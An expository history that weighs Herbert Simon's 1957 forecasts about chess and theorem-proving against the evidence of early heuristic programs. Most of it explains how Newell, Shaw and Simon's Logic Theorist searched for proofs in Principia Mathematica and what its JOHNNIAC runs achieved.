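# The Logic Theorist and other early heuristic programs as evidence for the 1958 AI forecasts

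## The 1957 speech and the evidence it cited

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told operations researchers at a dinner that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon was also speaking for Allen Newell. Since 1955 the two of them, with the programmer J. C. (Cliff) Shaw, had been writing programs that searched for solutions to problems no formula could solve. The first of these, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in elementary logic. Neither forecast came true by 1967, and a computer did not beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. Whether the forecasts were reasonable when Simon made them depends on what the programs of the day had done and how quickly they were improving.

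### The speech

Simon gave the speech at the banquet of the Twelfth National Meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Operations research uses mathematics to run organisations, in tasks such as scheduling a factory or deciding how much stock to hold. The society's journal published the text in its January–February 1958 issue as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). According to a note with the printed version, Simon gave the talk but the content was joint work, with Jacob's voice and Esau's hands in Genesis cited as the precedent. Simon was a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Newell worked there too but was employed by the RAND Corporation, the think tank in Santa Monica where Shaw programmed and the group had its computer, the JOHNNIAC.

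Simon's after-dinner talk was partly humorous. *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor Led* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes his story about who really invented the digital computer. The French engineer Prony had to produce a set of logarithm tables too large for one person to finish in a lifetime. In a bookshop, he opened Adam Smith at the chapter on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms like pins, with two workshops doing the same sums as a check on each other. Prony's workshops then gave Charles Babbage the idea that a machine could do the clerks' work. Simon, who was trained in economics and political science, concluded that the inventor was an economist and offered this as comfort to the "underdogs" of the soft sciences.

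The four predictions were meant seriously, and all had the same ten-year limit. Two were that a digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" and that one would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The other two were that a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value, and that psychologists would mostly state their theories as computer programs or as qualitative descriptions of programs.

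The chess prediction is easy to test because the chess world decides who its champion is. The mathematics prediction is less precise because no one officially decides which theorems are important. It does require the computer to discover a new theorem as well as prove it, so a program that proves a statement someone gives it would not qualify, however hard the statement.

Simon's tone alternated between caution and confidence. He said he did not want to surprise or shock anyone, then told the audience that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He added that their range would match that of the human mind in a "visible future". In the closing paragraph, which Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) reprints, he called all of this "my speculations", but a few lines later he said the way was open "to make the computer coextensive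 with the human mind".

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND and so a colleague of Newell and Shaw, soon objected in a letter that the journal received on 20 March 1958. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) sarcastically advises anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in his own time never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) sorts the complaint into three charges (incorrect, irresponsible, sensationalist) and responds to each. Forty years later, in an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

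### Algorithms and heuristics

Simon based his case for the predictions on operations research, his audience's own field. He said it had done well with well-structured problems, which people can state explicitly in numbers and solve with a known, practical technique. Most executive decisions involve ill-structured problems. A problem can be ill-structured because it is about words (Simon's example is an executive drafting a sick-leave policy), because its goal is vague (such as judging how good a school system is), or because nobody has a workable algorithm for it.

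In their 1957 papers, Newell, Shaw and Simon used "algorithm" to mean a procedure that is guaranteed to find a solution if there is one, however long it takes. A heuristic may find a solution, often quickly, but gives no guarantee. For example, trying every setting on a bicycle lock with three wheels of ten digits each is an algorithm, because it is certain to open the lock within 1,000 tries. If owners in a hurry tend to spin only one wheel when they lock up, a thief could use the heuristic of starting from the digits showing and changing one wheel at a time, which leaves just 27 settings to try. This heuristic fails if the owner spun two wheels.

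Simon claimed that people solve ill-structured problems by using heuristics, and that he and his colleagues had begun to learn how to program computers to use them too. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, he says that intuition, insight and learning no longer belong to humans alone, because any large, fast computer could be programmed to exhibit them.

Chess and formal logic have exact rules and an exact goal, so they are ill-structured only in the last of Simon's three senses, that no practical algorithm is available. Success with them would be rather weak evidence about sick-leave policies or school systems, where even stating the problem is difficult. The talk does not address this difference, which weakens its claim about the whole range of the human mind much more than its predictions about chess and theorems, because those predictions concern problems with exact rules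 and goals.

### The programs on the list

Simon told the audience that he could not go through the detailed evidence in the talk. He warned that examples of successful heuristic programs were "still very few" and then named six.

One was a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to distinguish the letter O from the letter A. The program was limited but influential. Newell heard Selfridge describe it at a RAND seminar in September 1954, and Simon's memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) dates Newell's commitment to simulating human thought from that day. Simon calls the system "rather primitive but operative", and it mattered more to Newell that the program worked than that it was primitive.

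Simon described the Logic Theorist most fully. He stressed that it discovered proofs and did not merely verify them, since a simple algorithm could verify them. Its test theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, so they were all known already. He also said that the literature described it more completely than any other program, which made it the one item on his list that a sceptic in the audience could study properly.

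Simon also cited a computer that designed small standard electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design. He named neither the machine nor the firm. Similar work was already in print. *Application of a digital computer to the design of power transformers* (Moore, Duboc and Zaphyr, 1956) described work at Westinghouse on large transformers. Manufacturers built most of these to order, and designing them was taking longer and longer as performance requirements tightened. Programs like these did commercial work, but a computer can do much of this work by running an engineer's formulas in order and moving to the next standard size whenever a design violates a limit. It is unclear whether the motor program was heuristic in Simon's sense.

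Simon said that one computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and that several others "know the rudiments of chess". His last example was the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed music using, he believed, the counterpoint of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina. A competent judge had told him that the results were aesthetically interesting.

The list supports the four predictions unevenly. The ILLIAC supports the music prediction. The Logic Theorist supports both the theorem prediction and the psychology prediction, since the group was also using it to predict how people behave when they solve the same problems. For the world chess championship, there are only some unnamed programs that could handle the rudiments of the game, which is the weakest claim on the list. Checkers adds some support because it is also a board game in which a program has to look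 ahead, but it is much simpler than chess.

### Two grounds for the forecast

Simon said the predictions rested on "these developments" and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Running a program once and reporting what it did is enough to show that a development has happened, but showing speed requires at least two measurements of the same thing at different dates, such as how a 1955 chess program and a 1957 one fared against the same opponents. None of the listed developments comes with an earlier result for comparison.

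There was some evidence that the field was moving quickly. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory, listed eight kinds of machine that seemed possible in the immediate future. They included machines for logical deduction, orchestrating a melody, designing electrical filters and translating between languages. Seven years later Simon could point to working programs for the first of these and for close relatives of the next two. But this progress showed how long it took to produce a first example, while the chess prediction depended on how long it would take to get from a first example to the best player in the world. No program had yet made that progress in any serious game.

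The group's own record has the same limitation and is also shorter than it can look in hindsight. In his memoir, Simon attributes three programs to the early years of the collaboration: the Logic Theorist, the NSS chess program (named after Newell, Shaw and Simon) and the General Problem Solver, which was meant to apply one method to many subjects. Only the Logic Theorist was running in time to count as evidence for the speech. The first report on the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), is dated 30 December 1958. Even Newell, Shaw and Simon's *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), which laid out the group's case to psychologists, came out months after the speech.

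| Date | Work | Stage reached | Before or after the speech | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Selfridge and Dinneen's letter recognition | Running on a computer | Before | Simon |
| March 1955 | Newell's design for a chess machine | Specified on paper, never implemented | Before | Simon |
| 15 December 1955 | Logic Theorist | Hand simulation: people carrying out the program's rules on paper | Before | Simon |
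| May 1956 | Westinghouse transformer design | Published | Before | Moore and colleagues |
| Summer 1956 | Logic Theorist | Running on the JOHNNIAC | Before | Simon |
| Summer 1957 | Means-ends analysis, the central idea of the General Problem Solver | An idea, drawn from the record of one person solving logic problems aloud | Before | Simon |
| **14 November 1957** | **The speech** | **Delivered in Pittsburgh** | | Simon and Newell |
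| January–February 1958 | The speech | Published | After | Simon and Newell |
| 1958 | *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* | Published | After | Newell and colleagues |
| 1958 | NSS chess program | Description published in October | After | Simon |
| 30 December 1958 | General Problem Solver | First report | After | Newell and Simon |

The dates for the group's unpublished steps are slightly less trustworthy than those on printed papers, because they come from Simon, writing forty years later about a close friend. Simon also probably knew more in November 1957 than the table shows. The collaboration's original purpose was to work on a chess program, and half-finished work that the audience could not check may well have added to his confidence.

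### Chess as a search problem

Shannon had worked out the terms in which nearly everyone in the 1950s thought about computer chess, and those terms also apply to the search for proofs. He described a way for a computer to play chess but did not program it, and Simon did the same in 1952.

A search tree starts from a position on the board. Lines connect that position to each one that a single legal move can reach, then connect each of those to the positions that the opponent's replies can reach, and so on. The number of lines leaving each point is its branching, and the number of layers is the depth. In chess, depth is counted in half-moves, each of which is one move by one player. With three moves available and three replies to each, a tree two half-moves deep ends in nine positions.

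Real chess offers about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a figure Shannon took from averages over many master games. One move by each side therefore gives roughly a thousand possibilities. A game lasts about 40 moves on each side, so Shannon estimated that play could continue from the opening position in 1,000^40, or 10^120, ways. He reckoned that a machine examining one of them every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. The division actually gives a figure nearer 10^106 years. Either figure makes perfect play by this method impossible in practice, although the procedure is a flawless algorithm in the sense above.

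The chess machine has to stop searching early and guess which side is ahead. Judging a position without looking at any further moves is called static evaluation. Shannon's rough formula for this gives each side a total and subtracts Black's from White's.

A pawn adds 1 point to its owner's total, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king is worth 200, more than all the other pieces together, so the program will never trade it. Each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) subtracts half a point from its owner's total, and each legal move a side has available adds a tenth of a point.

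Suppose White is a knight up and a pawn down, has one more isolated pawn than Black and has ten more legal moves. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 1, or 2.5 in White's favour. Shannon presented the formula as an illustration, and the two smallest weights were his rough guesses. He noted that it works only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White appears to be a queen ahead even though Black is about to recapture.

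Minimax uses these scores to choose the move that leaves a player with the highest score after the opponent's best reply. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. The second move may lead to some very good positions for White, but only if Black blunders.

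How well such a program plays depends heavily on how far ahead it can search, and the number of positions grows quickly with depth. At 30 moves per position, a tree four half-moves deep ends in 810,000 positions, and one six deep ends in 729 million. At one microsecond per position, Shannon's hypothetical machine would need under a second for the first tree, about twelve minutes for the second, and about a week for a tree eight deep. Real computers of the 1950s were far slower. Shannon aimed only for "a tolerably good game of chess".

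A chess program can also search deeper by considering fewer moves. If it considered only five of thirty possible moves in each position, it would face 15,625 positions at a depth of six half-moves, compared with 729 million in the full tree. But the best move may be among the twenty-five it ignores. Newell's 1955 design leaned toward this approach, with rules for stopping the search once it had found a good enough move.

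## How the Logic Theorist searched for proofs

The Logic Theorist's problems came from chapter 2 of *Principia*, which has about sixty theorems in the sentential calculus, the logic of "not", "or" and "implies" applied to whole statements. Given a theorem, the program looked for a series of legal steps from the axioms and earlier theorems to that theorem. As in chess, this means searching a tree, with logical expressions in place of board positions. In their 1958 paper for psychologists, Newell and colleagues described the problems as about as hard as high-school geometry.

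### The axioms and the rules

Letters such as p and q stand for statements. The symbol ¬ means "not", → means "implies", and ∨ means "or" in the sense that allows both statements to be true. *Principia* starts from five axioms.

| Number | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (p ∨ p) → p | If "p or p" is true, p is true |
| 1.3 | p → (q ∨ p) | If p is true, "q or p" is true |
| 1.4 | (p ∨ q) → (q ∨ p) | The two sides of an "or" can change places |
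| 1.5 | (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → (q ∨ (p ∨ r)) | In a string of "or"s, the first two statements can change places |
| 1.6 | (p → q) → ((r ∨ p) → (r ∨ q)) | If p implies q, then "r or p" implies "r or q" |

These look too obvious to be worth writing down. Newell and colleagues illustrate the first with the statement that if frogs are fish or frogs are fish, then frogs are fish, which is true even though frogs are not fish. They advise readers to forget the meanings and think of the task as turning some strings of symbols into others, which is all the program did.

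*Principia* defines "p implies q" (p → q) as an abbreviation for "not p or q" (¬p ∨ q). For example, "if it rains, the match is off" becomes "either it does not rain or the match is off".

Three rules produce new true expressions from old ones. Substitution puts any expression in place of a letter, and must do so everywhere the letter occurs. For example, putting p ∨ q for p in axiom 1.2 gives ((p ∨ q) ∨ (p ∨ q)) → (p ∨ q). Replacement exchanges an "implies" for its definition, or the reverse. Detachment gives B from proofs of both A and A → B.

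Like the rules of chess, these determine which steps are legal and give no help in choosing a good one.

### Working backward from the theorem

A program could start from the axioms and apply the rules in every possible way until it produced the theorem. The rules don't limit how many different expressions can be substituted for a letter, but suppose the program used only ten. Axiom 1.2 has one letter, axioms 1.3 and 1.4 have two each, and axioms 1.5 and 1.6 have three each, so the five axioms would produce 10 + 100 + 100 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,210 expressions before the program tried any detachments.

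The Logic Theorist started from the theorem it was trying to prove and worked back toward the axioms. To prove B when it had A → B in memory, it only needed to prove A. A then became a subproblem, an expression whose proof would complete the proof of the original theorem. Simon insists in his memoir that the program was not a "deduction machine" because it worked backward in this way. The finished proof still ran from axioms to theorem, and each step was a valid deduction.

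The program had four methods. The first could finish a proof, and the other three produced subproblems.

| Method | What the program wants | What it finds in memory | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | B | An expression that becomes B after substitutions and replacements | Nothing |
| Detachment | B | A → B | A |
| Forward chaining | a → c | a → b | b → c |
| Backward chaining | a → c | b → c | a → b |

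Chaining relies on the fact that if a implies b and b implies c, then a implies c. This follows from axiom 1.6. Substituting ¬a for r, b for p and c for q, and then rewriting each "or" as an implication, gives (b → c) → ((a → b) → (a → c)). Two detachments, using b → c and then a → b, give a → c. The programmers supplied chaining as a rule, so the program did not have to find this argument each time.

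The names "forward chaining" and "backward chaining" are confusing. *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026), which recounts getting a 1963 version of the program running again, describes forward chaining as working forward from known theorems. In Newell and colleagues' account, however, both methods work backward from the goal, and they differ in which end of the chain is already in memory.

Newell and colleagues illustrate the methods with the theorem p → p. The program has the axioms and theorem 2.07, p → (p ∨ p), in memory. Substitution fails, so the program tries detachment. Putting ¬p for q in axiom 1.3 gives p → (¬p ∨ p), which is the same as p → (p → p). The theorem would therefore follow if the program could prove p. But p stands for any statement, including false ones, so this subproblem can't be solved.

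Forward chaining does better at proving p → p. The program starts with theorem 2.07, p → (p ∨ p), and then only has to prove (p ∨ p) → p, which is axiom 1.2. Backward chaining would have found the same proof by starting with axiom 1.2 and then looking for theorem 2.07.

### Matching

All four methods depend on a routine called matching, which tries to change an expression in memory to make it identical to a target expression. The routine goes through both expressions part by part, and the target determines each change.

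Theorem 2.02, p → (q → p), is a good example because it follows from axiom 1.3 alone. The axiom is A → (B ∨ A), written here with capital letters to distinguish its variables from the theorem's.

1. The main connective is "implies" in both expressions, so nothing needs changing there.
2. On the left, the theorem has p and the axiom has A. The program substitutes p for A everywhere, which gives p → (B ∨ p).
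3. On the right, the theorem has an "implies" and the axiom has an "or". An "or" can become an "implies" only if its first part begins with "not". The program therefore substitutes ¬B for B, giving p → (¬B ∨ p), and replaces the connective, giving p → (B → p).
4. The theorem now has q where the axiom has B. Substituting q for B gives p → (q → p).
5. The last letters are both p, so the expressions are identical and the theorem is proved.

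Blindly substituting ten candidate expressions each for A and B in axiom 1.3 could have produced a hundred results. Matching produced the right one directly, because the theorem determined what A and B had to be.

Matching can also fail quickly. The program cannot match axiom 1.2, (A ∨ A) → A, to theorem 2.02, because the axiom's left side is a compound expression and the theorem's left side is the single letter p. It cannot substitute a longer expression for p, since it would then be proving a narrower theorem.

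### The similarity test

Even an attempted match that failed quickly took computing time, and the list of theorems in memory kept growing. The program therefore checked whether each theorem roughly resembled the target before trying to match the two. It described the left and right sides of each expression by counting the levels of nesting, the distinct letters and the places where a letter stands. For example, p ∨ p has one distinct letter and two places. In the substitution method, the program attempted a match only if the descriptions agreed. Detachment used a different similarity test.

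The table leaves out the levels of nesting, which do not affect the result for any of these pairs.

| Theorem wanted | Left side: different letters, places | Right side: different letters, places | Axiom in memory | Left side: different letters, places | Right side: different letters, places | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01: (p → ¬p) → ¬p | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.2: (A ∨ A) → A | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | Try matching |
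| 2.02: p → (q → p) | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1.3: A → (B ∨ A) | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | Try matching |
| 2.07: p → (p ∨ p) | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.3: A → (B ∨ A) | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | Reject |

The last result is a mistake. Substituting p for both A and B in axiom 1.3 gives theorem 2.07 in one step, which matching would have found. The test rejects the axiom because its right side has two different letters and the theorem's has only one. But substitution can turn two different letters into the same letter, so this difference doesn't rule out a proof.

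The similarity test is also wrong when substitution makes an expression longer. The expression (p ∨ q) → (r ∨ (p ∨ q)) is axiom 1.3 with p ∨ q for A and r for B, but its left side has two letters where the axiom has one. Oddly, Newell and colleagues illustrate matching with the axiom p → (q ∨ p) and the goal r → (r ∨ r). The axiom is 1.3 and the goal is theorem 2.07 with a different letter, so the similarity test would have kept this pair from reaching the matching routine.

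The programmers accepted such mistakes because the test, one of the program's heuristics, removed so much work. By Newell and colleagues' figures, the program attempted substitution in only about a tenth of the theorems in memory. Describing the axioms took about twenty seconds before work on the first theorem could begin, but it saved about a third of the computing time later.

### The order of the search

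An executive routine selected each method and the expression to apply it to. Newell, Shaw and Simon's *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), the main report on the program's behaviour, describes the order. The routine first tried substitution on the original theorem, using everything in memory. If that failed, it tried detachment. It immediately tried to prove each resulting subproblem by substitution, and added the subproblem to a list if the attempt failed. It then did the same with forward chaining and backward chaining.

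If the theorem was still unproved, the routine applied the same sequence to the next untried subproblem on the list. Any new subproblems this produced went on the end of the list. The program stopped when it found a proof, ran out of its allotted time, filled the memory or had no untried subproblems left.

In the basic procedure described in the 1957 report, the program took subproblems in the order they arose, so it dealt with those one step away from the theorem before those two steps away. This order favoured short proofs. A long proof had to wait while the program worked through a great many useless subproblems, and the program had little means of telling which ones were promising. Newell and colleagues mention that the executive routine could instead take "simple" subproblems first.

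### Two proofs

Theorem 2.01, (p → ¬p) → ¬p, means that a statement is false if it implies its own negation. The Logic Theorist proved it in about ten seconds, using only substitution.

1. (A ∨ A) → A. This is axiom 1.2.
2. (¬A ∨ ¬A) → ¬A. Substitute ¬A for A.
3. (A → ¬A) → ¬A. Replace the "or" on the left with "implies".
4. (p → ¬p) → ¬p. Substitute p for A.

The JOHNNIAC performed about 15,000 operations a second, so these four lines took roughly 150,000 operations. The program used many of them to find the right axiom and to do the bookkeeping needed to handle symbols on a machine built for arithmetic.

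Stefferud (1963) later rewrote the program as a teaching aid in *The Logic Theory Machine* and added a method for making replacements inside parts of an expression. When Shrager ran that code on a modern laptop, it found the same proof of 2.01, from axiom 1.2 with two substitutions. It got through all 23 theorems in the test in a few seconds.

Theorem 2.45 is ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, which means that if neither p nor q is true, then p is not true. The Logic Theorist took about twelve minutes to prove it, and the proof requires both detachment and substitution.

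The program could not produce 2.45 by substitution in any theorem in memory, so it looked for a theorem whose right side would match 2.45. Theorem 2.16 is (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A). Its right side becomes 2.45 when A is p and B is p ∨ q. The same substitutions turn its left side into p → (p ∨ q), which became the new subproblem. The program then tried substitution again and found theorem 2.2, A → (A ∨ B), which matches the subproblem when A is p and B is q.

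The written proof puts these discoveries in the opposite order.

1. A → (A ∨ B). This is theorem 2.2.
2. p → (p ∨ q). Substitute p for A and q for B.
3. (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A). This is theorem 2.16.
4. (p → (p ∨ q)) → (¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p). Substitute p for A and p ∨ q for B.
5. ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p. Detach the right side of line 4, using line 2.

The JOHNNIAC performs nearly eleven million operations in twelve minutes. Proving 2.45 takes only one more step of real reasoning than proving 2.01, so the Logic Theorist must have spent most of that time on theorems and subproblems that led nowhere, which the five lines of the proof don't show.

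### What people supplied

The experimenters loaded the program with the axioms, the definition of "implies", the rules of inference and the four methods. They had chosen the order of the methods and designed the similarity test. For each problem, they typed in the theorem to prove and a list of earlier theorems the program could take as given. In some variants of the program, a hint from the experimenter changed the order of the methods or the way the program described expressions.

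According to Newell and colleagues, the computer ran without human help once someone pushed the start button. It selected theorems to use, worked out substitutions, generated subproblems, and printed any proof it found. No one had programmed in the fact that theorem 2.45 followed from 2.16 and 2.2. The programmers could have predicted its route in detail only if a person had carried out the whole program by hand.

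By choosing which earlier theorems went on the program's list, the experimenters could make the same theorem easy or hard to prove. The proof of 2.45, for example, is short because 2.16 and 2.2 were already available, and Whitehead and Russell had arranged their chapter so that useful results came before the theorems that needed them. The experimenters also always chose which theorem to prove. The program could create subproblems while working on a theorem, but it had no method for deciding whether a new statement would be interesting to prove.

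### From index cards to the JOHNNIAC

Newell moved to Pittsburgh in 1955 to work on a chess machine. Simon writes that chess soon gave way to geometry, and geometry to logic, "for various technical and accidental reasons." Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's research, gives the technical reason that the computers of the day had too little memory for the chess program, and the accidental one that Simon owned a copy of *Principia*.

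On 15 December 1955, according to both Simon's memoir and Laird and Rosenbloom, Simon worked through the design by hand and found that it could produce proofs. Edward Feigenbaum, then an undergraduate in one of Simon's courses, remembered Simon walking into the classroom just after the Christmas vacation, when the design was still a set of rules on paper, and announcing, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." Feigenbaum recalled that the class looked blank. Shrager quotes his recollection from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI.

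A larger hand simulation followed one evening in January 1956. Simon described it in his autobiography, in a passage reprinted in *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Newell and Simon wrote each subroutine in English on an index card and made more cards for the axioms. They gave the cards to some graduate students, Simon's wife and the Simons' three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen. Each person carried out the instructions on a card when the person at the next level up called for them. The group proved the theorems it was given.

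The simulation with cards was decent evidence that the method could find proofs and that people could follow it without any talent for logic. It was much weaker evidence that a computer could carry out the method, because people can fill a gap in a badly worded instruction without noticing. The simulation also did not show how long a machine would take or whether the program would fit in its memory.

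Newell and Simon set out the full design in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), a 65-page RAND paper. Stanford University's copy, in Feigenbaum's papers, is dated 12 July 1956. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* gives 15 June for the first issue, but the file list at Bitsavers, an archive of scanned computer documents, also gives July. The paper was about specifying the system "rather than its realization in a computer", according to its abstract. Newell and Simon wrote the system's instructions in a notation called the Logic Language, which no computer of the time could run.

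That summer Newell and Simon took the work to the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. They described the program at the time as "essentially specified", and based their expectation that it would prove the sixty-odd theorems of chapter 2 on hand simulations. Shrager's introduction repeats the common claim that they arrived with a working program, but Shrager's history of the program, a page later, corrects it.

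Running the Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC required a new kind of programming language. Most programs of the time did arithmetic on numbers in memory locations that the programmer had assigned beforehand. This did not work for a proof search, because nobody could know in advance how many subproblems there would be or how long each expression would become. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore developed the Information Processing Language, or IPL, which stored everything in lists. Each cell of a list held a symbol and the location of the next cell, so a program could extend a list with any free cell in the machine. An item in one list could also lead to another list, which suited logical expressions because they contain smaller expressions.

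The JOHNNIAC had 4,096 words of fast memory and another 9,216 on slower magnetic drums, at 40 bits a word. The language, the program, the theorems and all the subproblems had to fit in this space, about 67 kilobytes in total. The group later had to abandon IPL-III, a version of the language that Newell thought beautiful, because it used too much memory. John McCarthy adopted many of IPL's ideas in Lisp, the language that most AI researchers used for decades.

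Debugging was also hard in an unfamiliar way. Shaw told McCorduck that the worst stage came after the program had stopped crashing. Its behavior then looked fairly sensible, and the programmers could not tell whether a strange result came from the heuristics or a mistake in the code. Shrager had the same trouble with the 1963 version.

Laird and Rosenbloom date the first machine proof, of theorem 2.01, to 9 August 1956. Simon also recalls in his memoir that the program was running that summer. Shrager puts the first machine proofs later, in "late 1956 and early 1957". The August date is more convincing because it is tied to a particular theorem and agrees with Simon's recollection. The accounts may not conflict by much, since a program can prove one easy theorem in August and still need months of work before it is ready for a long series of experiments.

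The computer results became public at the Western Joint Computer Conference in Los Angeles, which began on 26 February 1957. The proceedings contain *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* and a companion paper on the code, *Programming the logic theory machine* (Newell and Shaw, 1957).

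## What the Logic Theorist's machine runs showed

In the main experiment reported in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 of the 67 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*, in the book's order. It proved 38 of them, or 73%. For each theorem, the program could use the axioms and every earlier theorem in the chapter, including the ones it had failed to prove.

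This series of runs stopped at the fifty-second theorem, well before the end of the chapter. *LT Revisited* (O'Rorke, 1989) lists the theorems in order, and the fifty-second is 2.64. The program's best-known proof, of theorem 2.85, must therefore have come from another run, although Shrager attributes it to the same series as the 38 proofs.

### The 38 proofs

Most of the proofs were very short. A proof by substitution in a formula already in memory counts as one step, and each use of detachment or chaining adds another.

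| Result | Theorems | How the program got there |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in one step | 17 | Substitution alone |
| Proved in two steps | 19 | Detachment or chaining once, then substitution |
| Proved in three steps | 2 | Detachment or chaining twice, then substitution |
| Not proved | 14 | |

The average is 1.6 steps. Newell, Shaw and Simon remarked that the theorems in the first group looked like corollaries of the ones they came from, and usually stood close to them in the chapter. For example, Theorem 2.12 (p → ¬¬p) follows from Theorem 2.11 (p ∨ ¬p). Substituting ¬p for p gives ¬p ∨ ¬¬p, and rewriting the "or" as an "implies" gives 2.12.

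Substitution worked much better on the theorems than on the subproblems the program generated. It succeeded with 17 of the 52 theorems, or about one in three, but with only 21 of the 338 subproblems on which it was tried, or about one in sixteen. Whitehead and Russell had put many theorems right after the ones that imply them, so the program often had what it needed in memory. This ordering did not help with the subproblems, most of which did not lead to a proof.

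### How long the proofs took

Newell, Shaw and Simon measured effort in primitives. Each primitive took about 30 milliseconds, or some 450 JOHNNIAC operations, so a minute of computing was about 2,000 primitives.

In their 1958 paper for psychologists, "Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving," Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that about half of the proofs took less than a minute each. Most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each additional step. The 17 one-step proofs therefore probably make up most of the half that took under a minute. That would put the typical one-step proof below 2,000 primitives (the program's basic operations) and the typical two-step proof somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000.

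| Theorem | Steps | Primitives | JOHNNIAC time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 1 | About 330 | 10 seconds |
| 2.45 | 2 | About 24,000 | 12 minutes |
| 2.17 | 3 | 89,000 | 44.5 minutes |
| Each of 12 unproved theorems | Unknown | About 1,000,000 (estimate) | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Theorem 2.45 was a slow case for a two-step proof. The most expensive proof in the series was of 2.17, (¬q → ¬p) → (p → q), which means that if "not q" implies "not p", then p implies q. When O'Rorke rebuilt the program in the 1980s, the new version proved it like this:

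1. Forward chaining. ¬q → ¬p is an abbreviation for ¬¬q ∨ ¬p. Axiom 1.4 lets the two sides change places, which gives ¬p ∨ ¬¬q, or p → ¬¬q. It remains to prove (p → ¬¬q) → (p → q).
2. Detachment. By axiom 1.6, this follows if ¬¬q → q.
3. Substitution. Theorem 2.14 is ¬¬p → p, so the proof is complete.

A person who knows the axioms can check this in a minute or two, but the JOHNNIAC took 45 minutes to find a proof.

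The last row of the table is a forecast. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that the program could in principle prove 12 of the 14 theorems it had missed, using about a million primitives for each. All twelve would take about 100 hours, which RAND could have spared. According to HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, rented IBM machines took over most of RAND's computing in the late 1950s, and the JOHNNIAC became "a free good" for research. Memory was a more serious obstacle, since a search eleven times as long as the one for 2.17 would leave far more subproblems to store in the same 67 kilobytes.

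### Why theorem 2.13 was out of reach

Theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, is hardly more complicated than 2.11, p ∨ ¬p, but the Logic Theorist could not have proved it however long it ran.

In the usual proof of theorem 2.13, substituting ¬p for p in theorem 2.12 gives ¬p → ¬¬¬p. Axiom 1.6 then gives (p ∨ ¬p) → (p ∨ ¬¬¬p). Since p ∨ ¬p is theorem 2.11, detachment gives p ∨ ¬¬¬p, which is theorem 2.13.

The difficulty in proving 2.13 is the middle line, (p ∨ ¬p) → (p ∨ ¬¬¬p). The Logic Theorist could use detachment only when the implication followed by substitution from a single theorem in memory. This implication isn't in memory, and the program had no way to prove it first as a separate step, because each of its methods took one known theorem and left one thing to prove. O'Rorke describes the resulting proofs as "linear", meaning that each is a single chain with a known theorem attached at every link.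 The proof of 2.13 doesn't have this form because its middle line needs its own proof.

Chaining doesn't help either. It applies only to implications, and p ∨ ¬¬¬p can't be rewritten as one, because its first part doesn't begin with "not".

Of the 14 theorems the Logic Theorist failed to prove, it might have proved twelve with a longer search, if the estimate is right. It needed a new method to prove theorem 2.13.

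### What the earlier theorems contributed

The Logic Theorist could use all the earlier results in its proofs, even the ones it had failed to prove, so its 73% success rate does not mean that it could work out most of a chapter of *Principia* for itself.

O'Rorke measured how much this helped by testing versions of the rebuilt program on 92 theorems (all of those in chapter 2 and 25 from chapter 3). One version had to prove each theorem from the five axioms alone. Another followed the 1957 rule and added every theorem to its list after trying it, whether or not it had found a proof.

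The experiments also varied the number of subproblems the program could work on before giving up. In addition, they varied a restriction, carried over from the original program, that allowed detachment and chaining to use only theorems written as implications.

| Subproblems allowed | Restriction to implications | Proved from the axioms alone | Proved with all earlier theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
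| 15 | Yes | 22 (24%) | 70 (76%) |
| 15 | No | 26 (28%) | 71 (77%) |
| 200 | No | 35 (38%) | 84 (91%) |

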